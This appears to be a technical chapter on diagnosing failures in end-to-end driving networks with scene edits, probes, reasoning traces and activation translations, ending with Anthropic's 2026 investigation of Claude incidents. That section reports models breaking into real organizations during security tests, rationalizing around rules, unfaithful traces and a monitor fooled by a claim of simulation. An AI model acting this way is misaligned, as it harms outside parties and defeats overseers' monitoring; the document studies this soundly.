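|---|---|
| About 4 | The planner responds normally, but the network encoded the man too weakly |
| About 5.5 | The planner needed an unusually strong signal, so it discounted him |
| 12 | The planner discounted him, and the braking may come from an unnatural state |
| Never | The planner could not respond in this scene, or the direction is wrong |

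The first reading is hard to classify because the network had encoded the man, but too weakly for a planner that works well in other scenes. Whether this is a perception failure or a decision failure again depends on the standard expected of the planner. Investigators could set that standard by measuring how many false alarms the car would give on ordinary roads if it braked at 1.7.

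## Edited scenes: testing whether a hazard changed the plan

Editing the scene requires only a way to run the network, while internal interventions require access to its activations. For the invented crash, investigators would erase the crouching man from the recording, run the same network on the edited version and compare the new plan with the original. If the two plans match, his presence did not affect the car's plan. The method also works on text. Anthropic edited the transcripts of language-model agents in its 2026 investigation of incidents involving Claude.

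The comparison needs a control because almost any edit can disturb a plan. Guo, Chen and colleagues found in *CADET* (2026), the audit described earlier, that even deleting an irrelevant road user can change the plan. Investigators should therefore also test an edit that ought not to affect the driving, such as darkening the image. If erasing the man moves the plan by 40 centimeters and darkening the image moves it by 90, the 40-centimeter shift is weak evidence that the plan depended on him.

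### Erasing a person from a recording

An edit has to remove every sign of the hazard from all the network's inputs, which can include several cameras, earlier frames and lidar points. Image software fills the gap with plausible background, a technique called inpainting.

Shadows and reflections can reveal that an object was removed from a scene. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate three removal tools on a five-point scale. The best tool, which could also erase shadows, reflections and glare outside the object's outline, averaged 4.61, while the others averaged 3.65 and 3.40. The researchers discarded edits that left clues to the removed object, such as the red glow of a car's taillights.

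A separate detector can check the edits. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, ran one on their images, and it found the pedestrian in 100% of the originals, 8.5% of the images with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the relit ones. As a second check, they pasted inpainted patches onto empty road, which moved the plans by 5% to 17% as much as removing a pedestrian did. This check is also needed because the driving network may respond to traces that the detector misses.

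### Six driving networks and 787 cases

Yang and colleagues used two measures:

F = D(original plan, plan with the pedestrian removed)

I = D(original plan, plan with the scene relit)

D is the average distance between the car's positions in the two plans, compared every 0.1 seconds over 2.5 seconds. Relighting made the image darker, bluer and noisier, roughly like night. If a network's plan depends on the pedestrian and not on the lighting, its F should be much larger than its I.

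A response counted as genuine avoidance if it met three conditions:

- **The plan moved.** F was at least 0.5 meters.
- **It moved away from the pedestrian.** The average clearance from the pedestrian's recorded path was at least 0.5 meters greater than in the plan made without the pedestrian.
- **It moved more than under relighting.** F was larger than I, where a relit plan existed.

The researchers tested six released networks on 246 scenes from Singapore with a pedestrian near the car's path. At the recorded speeds, 35 of the 1,476 combinations of network and scene met all three conditions. In most of the scenes, the recording car was stationary and its plan did not need to change, so the low figure is not alarming in itself.

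They therefore reran every scene with the car's speed input set to 4 and then 8 m/s (14 and 29 km/h). Across all three speeds, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a meter of that person in 787 of 4,428 cases. Only 15 of those (1.9%) showed genuine avoidance. For every network, the median clearance changed by at most 3 centimeters and the median planned distance by at most 8.

When plans did change, they often moved closer to the pedestrian. Among 121 such cases at the recorded speeds, clearance increased in 43 and decreased in 42. SimLingo's plans moved closer in 32 cases and further away in 13. SimLingo is the camera-only network from the Safe2Drive tests.

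To compare the network with human drivers, the researchers used a separate set of frames from Boston and Singapore. They scored, from −1 to 1, how much safer each plan became when the pedestrian was visible. The score combines whether the plan avoids contact, how close it comes to the pedestrian, how soon it comes within a meter and its average clearance. For the human reference, they replaced the network's plan with the path the human driver took.

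| Driver | Planned distance (human = 1) | Safety benefit of the visible pedestrian | Average F / average I | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5% / 36.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1% / 29.8% |
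| Alpamayo 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2% / 11.2% |
| Human | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | – |

The "removed" collision rates count contact with the place where the pedestrian would have been. They are close to the "visible" rates, so removing the pedestrian from the image had little effect on how often the networks collided. DiffusionDrive collided fairly rarely because it planned to drive only half as far as a human. An investigator who looked only at its collision rate might wrongly conclude that it yields to pedestrians. The human score of 0.57 is a rough reference, because the human's path also differed from the networks' plans for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian.

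The 1.9% figure has several limits. The tests were open-loop, so each network made one plan from a recorded moment and could not correct it. The same scene could count up to 18 times, once for each combination of network and speed, so the 787 cases are not independent. There was no relit plan at the simulated speeds, which removed one of the conditions and made avoidance easier to achieve.

The simulated speeds also conflict with the images when a network receives several past frames from a parked car along with a speed of 8 m/s. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 both use past frames. SimLingo has a different disadvantage, because it learned to drive in a simulator and the scenes were real. Yang and colleagues consider it the only network outside its training domain on the 246 scenes. On the frames used for the table, DiffusionDrive, LTF and DiffusionDriveV2 were also outside theirs.

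A closed-loop test, in which the network keeps replanning as the car moves, suggests that the open-loop method is not the whole explanation. Cercola and colleagues ran Alpamayo 1.5, an Nvidia network that writes out its reasoning before it plans, in reconstructed scenes where the car in front stopped. In the 24 scenes where the network had to brake to avoid a collision, it slowed by about 2 m/s compared with runs in which the other car kept moving, but it still hit the stopped car in 13 of them.

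### Adding a hazard instead

The natural way to test whether a hazard changed the plan in an incident is to remove the hazard from the scene. To learn how a network responds in similar scenes, researchers can instead add a hazard to ordinary recordings, so they don't have to rely on scenes where the car was parked.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) added a pedestrian or a stationary car to recorded driving scenes, at a point that the recording car reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. They drew each object consistently in every camera and past frame, and changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. A detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The researchers then measured how many more plans were safe when the network's input included the object.

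| Network | Recordings | Increase in safe plans (standing pedestrian, 2 seconds ahead) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia | 35.7 points |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia | 15.9 points |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 17.6 points |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 12.3 points |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 2.1 points |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.0 points |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.7 points |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 points |

Even in the best result, 62% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were unsafe. Excluding scenes where hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results.

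Alpamayo 1.5 improved about twice as much on the Nvidia recordings, which resemble its training data, as on NAVSIM, the collection that also supplied Yang and colleagues' 246 scenes. The NAVSIM score is defined slightly differently, since it also requires the car to stay on the road. Theodoridis and colleagues regard NAVSIM as a strong shift from the Alpamayo networks' training conditions, because the networks received fewer camera views and frames spaced further apart. Part of the weak response in the removal study may come from this unfamiliar input. An investigator can reduce this problem by using the incident's own recording in its original format.

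Changing a plan more in response to a hazard does not necessarily make it safer. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven networks on 3,181 edited versions of real scenes, each with an added hazard. The networks' plans entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most, by 2.20 meters on average, but they still entered the hazard area in 78.9% of the scenes. ST-P3's plans changed by only 1.57 meters on average and entered it about as often, in 78.1%.

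The same could happen in the invented crash. If the car had braked at a gentle 1 m/s² from the moment the man appeared, F would be about one meter, twice the threshold for counting the plan as changed, but the car would still have hit him at about 38 km/h.

### Removing one object at a time

Investigators may not know in advance which object affected the plan. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) introduces Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis, which removes each detected object in turn and ranks the objects by how far their removal shifts the plan.

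The researchers applied it to Alpamayo 1 using 210 scenes and 3,062 pairs of original and edited images. Because the network samples its plans at random, they compared the average of several plans before and after each edit. Removing a bus moved the average plan by 0.66 meters, a truck by 0.51, a traffic light by 0.48, a person by 0.46 and a car by 0.35. Red traffic lights had a larger effect than green ones (0.76 meters versus 0.23), but the software could identify the color of only 119 of 531 lights.

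These averages are plausible, but results for individual objects were unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept the same rank, and about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. In one scene, a tennis racket ranked first. Panda and colleagues suggest that the network combines cues from several objects. For example, a person in a crosswalk and two red lights are all reasons for the car to stop, so removing any one of them may barely change the plan. Random variation between sampled plans could also explain some of the instability.

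Erasing larger objects tended to have larger effects, but part of the difference may come from the edit itself, because erasing a bus changes much more of the image than erasing a pedestrian. Repainting an equally large patch of an empty wall would be a useful control. The networks also received a single front-camera image, with all other cameras blacked out, which is far from how Alpamayo 1 normally operates.

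An investigator applying this method to one crash should repeat the runs many times with and without the object, and should also remove related objects together. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left while two vehicles approach. Removing only one vehicle wouldn't show that it matters, because the car would still have to wait for the other.

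### Causal confusion

Developers train many driving networks to imitate recorded human driving. A network can do this well by relying on something that accompanies the human's action but does not cause it. Researchers call this causal confusion, and it is one reason a visible hazard may have little effect on the network's plan.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an early example, in which a network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the human brake. It will match the recordings closely, but it may not brake for a pedestrian when it drives by itself, because nobody presses the brake to turn on the light.

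A car's own past movements can act like that light. In earlier driving experiments that de Haan and colleagues cite, giving a network the car's previous positions improved its predictions of recorded driving. But when the network drove in simulation, the distance it covered fell by almost half and its collisions nearly doubled. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a related "inertia problem". Stopped cars in the training data usually stayed stopped, so a network could learn not to accelerate at low speed, and then fail to set off again after stopping.

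Such shortcuts remain a problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), researchers have found separate fixes for many cases, but no fix has been shown to work in a case other than its own. They also disagree about what to call the problem, since some attribute it to the difference between training and deployment rather than to causal confusion.

Alpamayo 1.5 depends heavily on the car's recent movement. Cercola and colleagues removed one type of input at a time and measured how far the plan shifted forward or backward. Removing the movement history had roughly ten times the effect of blanking the cameras. The cameras mattered relatively more for sideways movement. The forward and backward result fits a network that has learned mostly to keep the car at its current speed, which is a good prediction in ordinary driving but dangerous when someone is in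 the lane.

More training on ordinary driving can make a model's plans respond less to a hazard. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h. Its score on a standard driving test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. But a stationary car ahead raised its rate of safe plans by 10.4 points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. The first two stages used different components to produce the plan, so the drop from 10.4 to 4.9 may have more than one cause.

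Standard tests can miss this because they compare plans with what a human driver did. Yang and colleagues found that removing the pedestrian changed each network's average distance from the human's path by at most 7 centimeters.

### Combining a removal test with a probe

An unchanged plan does not show whether the network failed to encode the hazard or encoded it and gave it no weight. Suppose one network encodes nothing about the crouching man, while another encodes him clearly but its planner ignores him. When investigators erase him from the scene, neither plan changes, so F is zero for both. The 1.9% result therefore shows that the six networks rarely avoided pedestrians, but it does not show whether perception or decision failed.

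A probe supplies the missing information, subject to the limits described earlier. Investigators would run it on the original recording and check whether it detected the man early enough for braking to have worked.

| | Plan changed when the man was erased | Plan did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe found him in time** | The network probably used the information, but the response was inadequate: likely decision failure | The network had the information but probably did not use it: likely decision failure |
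| **Probe did not find him in time** | Something about the man or the edit affected the plan: undetermined | The network probably did not encode him in time: likely perception failure |

**The hazard was encoded, and the plan changed.** In Cercola and colleagues' simulated scenes with Alpamayo 1.5, a probe distinguished a blocked lane from an empty one with a ROC-AUC of 0.998, but at 8 to 12 meters every scene produced plans that entered the space occupied by the obstacle. At 8 meters, most plans responded to the obstacle by braking almost to a stop, but too late.

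The researchers then added the obstacle's exact position as a constraint while the network generated its path. The share of plans that entered the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining cases were at 8 meters, where some obstacles left no room to stop. The network could therefore produce a safe path in most cases but gave the obstacle too little weight.

**The model encoded the man, but the plan did not change.** Before calling this a decision failure, investigators should also run the probe on the edited recording. If the probe's score stays high after the man is removed, it was responding to something else, such as the parked vans. They should also check whether removing him should have changed the plan. A car already waiting at a red light may plan to stay still whether or not a pedestrian is present. That explanation cannot apply to the invented crash, because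 the car never slowed down.

Retraining can provide further evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues used edited scenes to retrain only the part of ReCogDrive that generates the plan, leaving the part that interprets images unchanged. Averaged over all their inserted objects and distances, the increase in safe plans grew from 0.5 to 41.4 points. In 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, the share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The unchanged part must already have supplied useful information about blocked roads. These results are for many scenes together, so they do not show what the network encoded in any particular one.

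**Not encoded, and the plan did not change.** Here the two tests agree, but most of the evidence for a perception failure comes from the probe. Investigators would expect an unchanged plan if the network had not encoded the man, but they could also see one if the network had encoded him and a weak probe had missed him. So they still need to show that the probe works in similar scenes.

**The hazard was not encoded, but the plan changed.** This looks contradictory, since absent information cannot affect a plan. Panda and colleagues found a similar pattern without a probe, by directly comparing activations at the point where the language model passes information to the path generator. In 16.9% of their edits, removing an object changed these activations by less than the median amount but changed the plan's accuracy by more than the median amount. They called these cases "silent". Splitting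 the results at the medians would have produced some silent cases even if the two measures were unrelated. The path generator can also greatly amplify small differences in its input.

In a crash inquiry, the probe may have missed the man because the network encoded him in a different form, or encoded him too late to prevent the crash but early enough to change the plan. The edit may also have changed something else, such as reflections on the wet road. Investigators can test for this by repainting a similar patch of empty road in the scene.

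The network may also have encoded the man as an object but not as a person. If it classified him as litter, it might have planned to move slightly to one side. Erasing him would remove that adjustment, so the plan would change even though a probe for pedestrians correctly found nothing. To test this, investigators could replace him with a heap of litter of the same size. If the plan matches the one from the original recording, the network probably classified him as litter, and the failure was one of perception.

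## Models' explanations and text translations of their activations

Some systems write down what they detect in a reasoning trace, the text a model produces before or while it acts. If the network in the invented crash had written "person crouching in the lane" two seconds before impact, investigators would have had evidence that it encoded the person. But a trace can leave things out, and it can give reasons that had no effect on the action. Researchers have therefore built tools that translate a model's activations into words, which they can compare with the trace.

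### Driving models that write before they plan

Nvidia's Alpamayo models take in camera images and the car's recent movement, write out their reasoning, and then generate a path. In the invented crash, where the car kept its speed, the diagnosis would depend on what the model wrote in its reasoning.

| Trace | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| "Person crouching in the lane, stop" | The network encoded the man, but its plan did not follow the trace: decision failure |
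| "Litter ahead, keep speed" | The network misclassified him: perception failure |
| "Lane clear, keep speed" | Undetermined, because the network may have encoded him without mentioning him |

The first trace is the most informative, since a network is unlikely to output a description of a crouching person by chance. A vaguer warning is weaker evidence because a network might output "watch for pedestrians" on every street with parked vans, so investigators should count how often it does so when nobody is there. They also need to know which camera frames the trace describes, because a car at 50 km/h travels seven meters in the half second the network might take to generate it.

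The path may not depend on the text at all. In an Alpamayo model, the language model passes activations to a separate path generator, and those activations can carry information from the images that the text leaves out. The text may then be only a side output, like the obstacle list that made almost no difference to DriveInsight's driving.

Investigators can test this by replacing "lane clear, keep speed" in the trace with "person in the lane, stop", then generating the path again with the same images and random choices. If the car now stops, the path depends on the text. As a control, they should also reword the original trace without changing its meaning, because any unfamiliar wording might disturb the plan.

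Investigators can also remove the man from the images and check whether the reasoning trace and the plan change, an approach Manalu and colleagues used to measure how closely reasoning and action are linked. If only the trace changes, the plan did not depend on the man, even though the trace described him. If the plan changes but the trace does not, the plan used information that the trace left out.

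Cercola and colleagues found that how far ahead Alpamayo 1.5 planned to drive depended much more on the car's recent movement than on its cameras. This is a reason to doubt that an Alpamayo trace would fully explain the car's speed. A trace such as "keeping speed because the lane is clear" could describe the road accurately but leave out the main influence on the plan.

Language models that only write text can also contradict their own reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly answered 48, even though its calculations consistently gave the correct answer, 24.

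### Three faults in reasoning traces

A trace is faithful if it describes the factors that produced the action. It can be unfaithful in three ways, and each could mislead a crash investigator differently.

| Fault | Example in the invented crash | Possible wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out a factor that mattered | The network plans a slight swerve around the man but writes only about the vans | It did not encode him |
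| It names a factor that did not matter | The network writes "slowing for the person" but is slowing for a junction | Its plan responded to him |
| It justifies a choice already made | The network settles on keeping its speed, then writes that the object is probably litter | It kept its speed because it misclassified him |

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation omits an influence by adding a factor to the prompt and measuring its effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 instructions that included a line of code rewarding even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the line. The result was sensitive to small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

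An omission rate should count only cases where the planted factor changed the answer. Suppose researchers add a hint to 1,000 questions, the hint changes 200 answers, and the trace mentions it in 60 of those. The omission rate is 140 out of 200, or 70%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions would give 14% and make the traces look far more faithful than they are.

To test whether a named factor mattered, researchers have to change it and see whether the action changes. If the car slows just as much after they erase the person it was supposedly slowing for, the reason in the trace was wrong.

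Justifications after the fact are harder to detect, because the reason given may be one that could have produced the action. Investigators can test for this by repeatedly cutting the reasoning trace off before the reason appears and having the model act immediately. If it takes the original action in 49 of 50 runs, the written reason probably did not produce the choice, although the network may already have computed the same reason internally.

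Some traces record the rationalization openly. Anthropic used a language model to search its training runs for episodes in which a Claude model recognized a rule, then argued its way around it. The search flagged 2.0% to 2.7% of episodes late in training for five models. In one episode, the model noticed that it had used a forbidden method, wrote that it was too late to change, and used a technicality to justify continuing. These rates exclude any rationalizing that the models did not write down.

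### Newer models may reveal less

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can use a system's actions, outputs and other evidence to judge what it is doing and whether it is working as it should. Reasoning traces are a valuable part of that evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring them, but warns that the method misses some misbehavior and that development choices could weaken it.

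There are signs that newer models depend less on written reasoning. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are less monitorable than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can do a task without a trace has less need to write down the steps that matter. A faithfulness rate measured on an older model may therefore be too high for a newer one, so investigators should test the version involved in the incident.

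A misleading trace can also cause an automated monitor to err. In one of the incidents Anthropic investigated in 2026, a monitor judged a Claude model's actions harmless because the model had claimed that its surroundings were simulated.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder translates a list of activations into a few short passages of text. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The describer turns activations into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into activations. Nobody has a correct description to compare the text with, so Anthropic counts a description as good if the reconstructor can recover the activations from it.

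Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the two models as follows:

1. **Collect examples.** They ran the model under study on passages of text and saved the activations at the end of each passage, from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarized what a language model would need to keep track of at that point.
2. **Teach both models the basic task.** The describer learned to write the summary from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summary.
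3. **Describe new activations.** The researchers inserted new activations into the describer's prompt in place of a word, and it wrote a description.
4. **Reconstruct them.** The reconstructor read only the description and estimated the original activations.
5. **Update both models.** The describer received a higher reward the closer the estimate was, while the reconstructor learned directly from its error. The researchers repeated steps 3 to 5 many times.

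The error is the squared distance between the original activations, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ. The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activations. If that error is 0.50 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The first two steps typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

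Suppose a network encodes a crouching person on a wet street, but the description mentions only the wet street. The reconstructor will then produce something closer to the activations for an empty street, and the describer should receive a lower reward than if it had mentioned the person. But if the person changes the activations only slightly, the difference in reward will be small. At an FVE of 0.70, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variation, and information about the person could be in that 30%.

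Text can give a low reconstruction error without being readable. In early experiments without the first two steps, some describers began producing gibberish even as reconstruction improved. A training penalty also helps keep the text readable. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

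### Do the translations match what the model encodes?

One way to check a translation is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes. When Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the translation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words to fit "mouse" instead, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the translation had captured something that affected the output.

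They also changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation for the odd-number test. Steering the model with the difference made it give odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The edit added no new number, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than promoting a particular answer.

Other methods have supported some translations. In one test, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The translations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to the output, also found that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's.

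The largest experiment examined whether the model represented its situation as a test. The researchers translated the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any translation referred to a test. They flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets of actual tests. In seven of those 10 sets, the model's own text never mentioned being tested.

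The rates also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model toward or away from representations of being tested. Rewriting test questions to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Such rates do not measure how strongly a model represents something. They also depend on the rule for combining translations. If each translation had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged by mistake. With a 1% chance, 39% would be.

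Translations can also miss what the model has plainly written. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model's suggestion that it might be in a test appeared more often in its responses than in the translations. Random sampling explains part of this, because the remark was a small part of a long response. But even translations taken right next to the remark did not mention a test. Investigators should therefore not treat the absence of a hazard from a translation as proof that the model had not encoded it.

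### Confabulation

A translation can contain confident but false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false statements were common and did not become rarer with more training.

Most false claims were still related to the subject, and claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. True claims were more likely to recur in translations taken at neighboring words. If ten neighboring translations mention a person in the road and one adds that he is holding an umbrella, investigators should give much more weight to the person than to the umbrella.

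Reconstructing the activations from a translation offers another, weak check on the translation's claims. Deleting true claims usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

All of these checks used claims about the input text, which people can verify. A claim such as "the model is looking for an excuse to continue" can't be verified this way, so it may be more or less reliable than the claims that were checked. The describer is also a full language model, so it could infer something that the activations do not contain, as a very flexible probe could.

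It is also impractical to translate every point in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because each translation runs to about 500 tokens. Investigators have to choose which points to translate, and they should do so before they see any results, as with a probe's threshold.

### The template lens

mischief (2026), in *the logit lens zoo*, loosely describes a lens as anything that turns activations into fairly readable output, usually scores for individual words. The template lens, or T-lens, is a lens Anthropic used in its incident investigation. It compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a particular word in a large collection of text.

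To build a template for "real", researchers would run the model on the collection, save the activations just before every appearance of "real", and average them. They could then score a new set of activations, h, by how closely it points in the same direction:

score = (h · template) / (‖h‖ ‖template‖)

This is cosine similarity, a common measure of resemblance. Suppose there are only two activations, and the templates are (0.6, 0.8) for "real" and (0.8, −0.6) for "fake". If the model's activations at some point are (2, 1), the score is 0.89 for "real" and 0.45 for "fake". The activations resemble those that usually come before "real", even if the model's next word is something else.

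A high score for a single word like "real" does not show what the model represents as real, and the template may mix several uses of the word, as in "real estate" and "real time". Scores are most useful when compared with scores from similar passages where the suspected idea should be absent.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how much an activation raises, on average, the chance that the model will later produce a given word, whereas the template lens measures resemblance. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, predicts that the Jacobian lens will be useful in investigations, for example as a source of hypotheses about unusual behavior, but limited.

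### Questioning the model directly

Investigators can also cut an incident transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question and let the model answer. This takes fewer resources than training an autoencoder, and the question can address the exact point in dispute. But the wording of the question can affect the answer. Anthropic found that Claude models often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

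Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer translations. A question prompts the model to go back over the whole transcript, so it may connect clues it hadn't connected when it acted. If investigators ask the driving network, "Was there a person in the lane?", it might find the man in the images only because the question directed it to look, and an encoding failure would then look like a decision failure. The describer receives activations from only one point, so it has less material for new inferences.

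The other reason is that a deceptive model might lie when questioned, whereas training rewards the describer for capturing what the activations contain. Neither reason is a direct test of which method is more accurate. The describer can confabulate, and some information may be in a form it cannot put into words.

A third option combines the two methods by training a model to answer questions about activations. The answers again depended on wording, with simple changes to the questions shifting scores by about 10%, and the trained models sometimes confidently gave made-up explanations. A question such as "Did the model notice the pedestrian?" also suggests its own answer, while an unprompted translation that mentions a pedestrian is produced without that cue.

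In its incident investigation, Anthropic trusted traces and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It treated translations and template scores as less certain, but took agreement between the two as meaningful evidence that the model had encoded an idea.

Anthropic has also begun to use these tools outside investigations. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that tools for translating activations into text were forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production, though they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. A monitor can be useful even if many of its alerts are false, because a person can check them, but an investigator explaining one incident needs more confidence in each result.

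### When the trace and the translation agree or conflict

Suppose investigators had both a trace and a translation from the invented crash, taken early enough for the car to stop.

| Trace | Translation | What investigators may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the man | Mentions the man | The network probably encoded him in time, which points to a decision failure |
| Does not mention him | Mentions him repeatedly | It may have encoded him without writing about him, or the translation may be a confabulation |
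| Mentions him | Does not mention him | It probably encoded him, because translations often miss things |
| Does not mention him | Does not mention him | Weak evidence of a perception failure |

Agreement between the trace and the translation is weaker evidence if the translated activations come from after the trace mentions the man. The word "person" is then part of the text the model is processing, and the translation may just repeat it, since translations sometimes quote earlier text word for word. Investigators should therefore use activations from before the trace first mentions him.

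The second row is the easiest to overinterpret. A model can leave something out of its explanation without concealing it, because a network encodes far more than it writes. Investigators should first translate activations from similar scenes without a pedestrian. If "person in the road" also appears in 15% of those translations, a single appearance in the crash translations means little. If it almost never appears in those scenes but appears at many points before the crash, a probe for pedestrians would be a sensible next test.

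Even if a trace and a translation both mention the man, that information may not have affected the plan. To test this with the autoencoder, investigators could change "person" to "litter" in the translation, reconstruct activations from both versions, and steer the network with the difference in a scene where it normally brakes for a crouching person. If the car no longer brakes, the network normally uses that information. Investigators can then make the same change in the replay of the crash to see whether the network used the information there.

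## Anthropic's 2026 investigation of Claude incidents

In 2026, Anthropic investigated why several of its Claude models had attacked real organizations during security tests. It had complete transcripts, reasoning traces, activations and the models themselves, far more evidence than usually survives a crash of a car driven by an end-to-end model. Even so, it changed its explanation within about six weeks.

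### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The prompts did not list the systems in scope, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block attacks.

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
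- **An internal research model** broke into an unrelated organization's system after its assigned target shut down.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional one, and copied and changed its users' records.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into an outside organization's machine after it had accidentally made its target unreachable and failed to abort the task.

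Anthropic found the first three incidents in a review of about 141,000 test runs. The fourth came to light in August, and a search of 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe.

In each case, the hazard was that the target was real and not part of the exercise. The evidence for this included genuine security certificates, working websites and real users' data. All of it reached the models as text, so there is no doubt that they received it, and the dispute is about how they interpreted it.

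### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed the incidents mainly to a false belief that the internet was simulated. The prompts had ruled out internet access, the reasoning traces regularly called the internet a simulation, and security exercises often contain realistic details. Anthropic therefore described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). By the definitions used so far, this explanation describes a perception failure.

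Some facts in the July report did not fit that explanation. Opus 4.7 attacked the company in four runs and recognized each time that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year as 2026, which was correct.

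Outside critics objected that Anthropic had inferred beliefs from reasoning traces, which can be misleading. They asked whether Anthropic had examined the activations, or inserted statements that the target was real to see whether the attacks stopped. AISI, the UK institute, was more cautious about a separate Mythos 5 incident in its own tests. It was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

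By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed as an open question whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that they had access to the real internet. It also noted that the tests had contributed to the incidents by giving the models false information about internet access.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. It now identified one problem as recklessness, meaning that Claude continued with a task even when this could cause harm, which is a decision failure. The other was biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, which is harder to classify.

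### Rerunning edited transcripts

The September assessment relied heavily on resampling. Anthropic cut off a transcript just before an important action, edited it, and had the same model continue it many times. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the replies of outside systems. A language model then graded whether the attack had continued.

Edits at two different points in the transcript test different steps:

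| What investigators change | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A tool output, the text a model receives after running a command or opening a page | Whether evidence changes the action |
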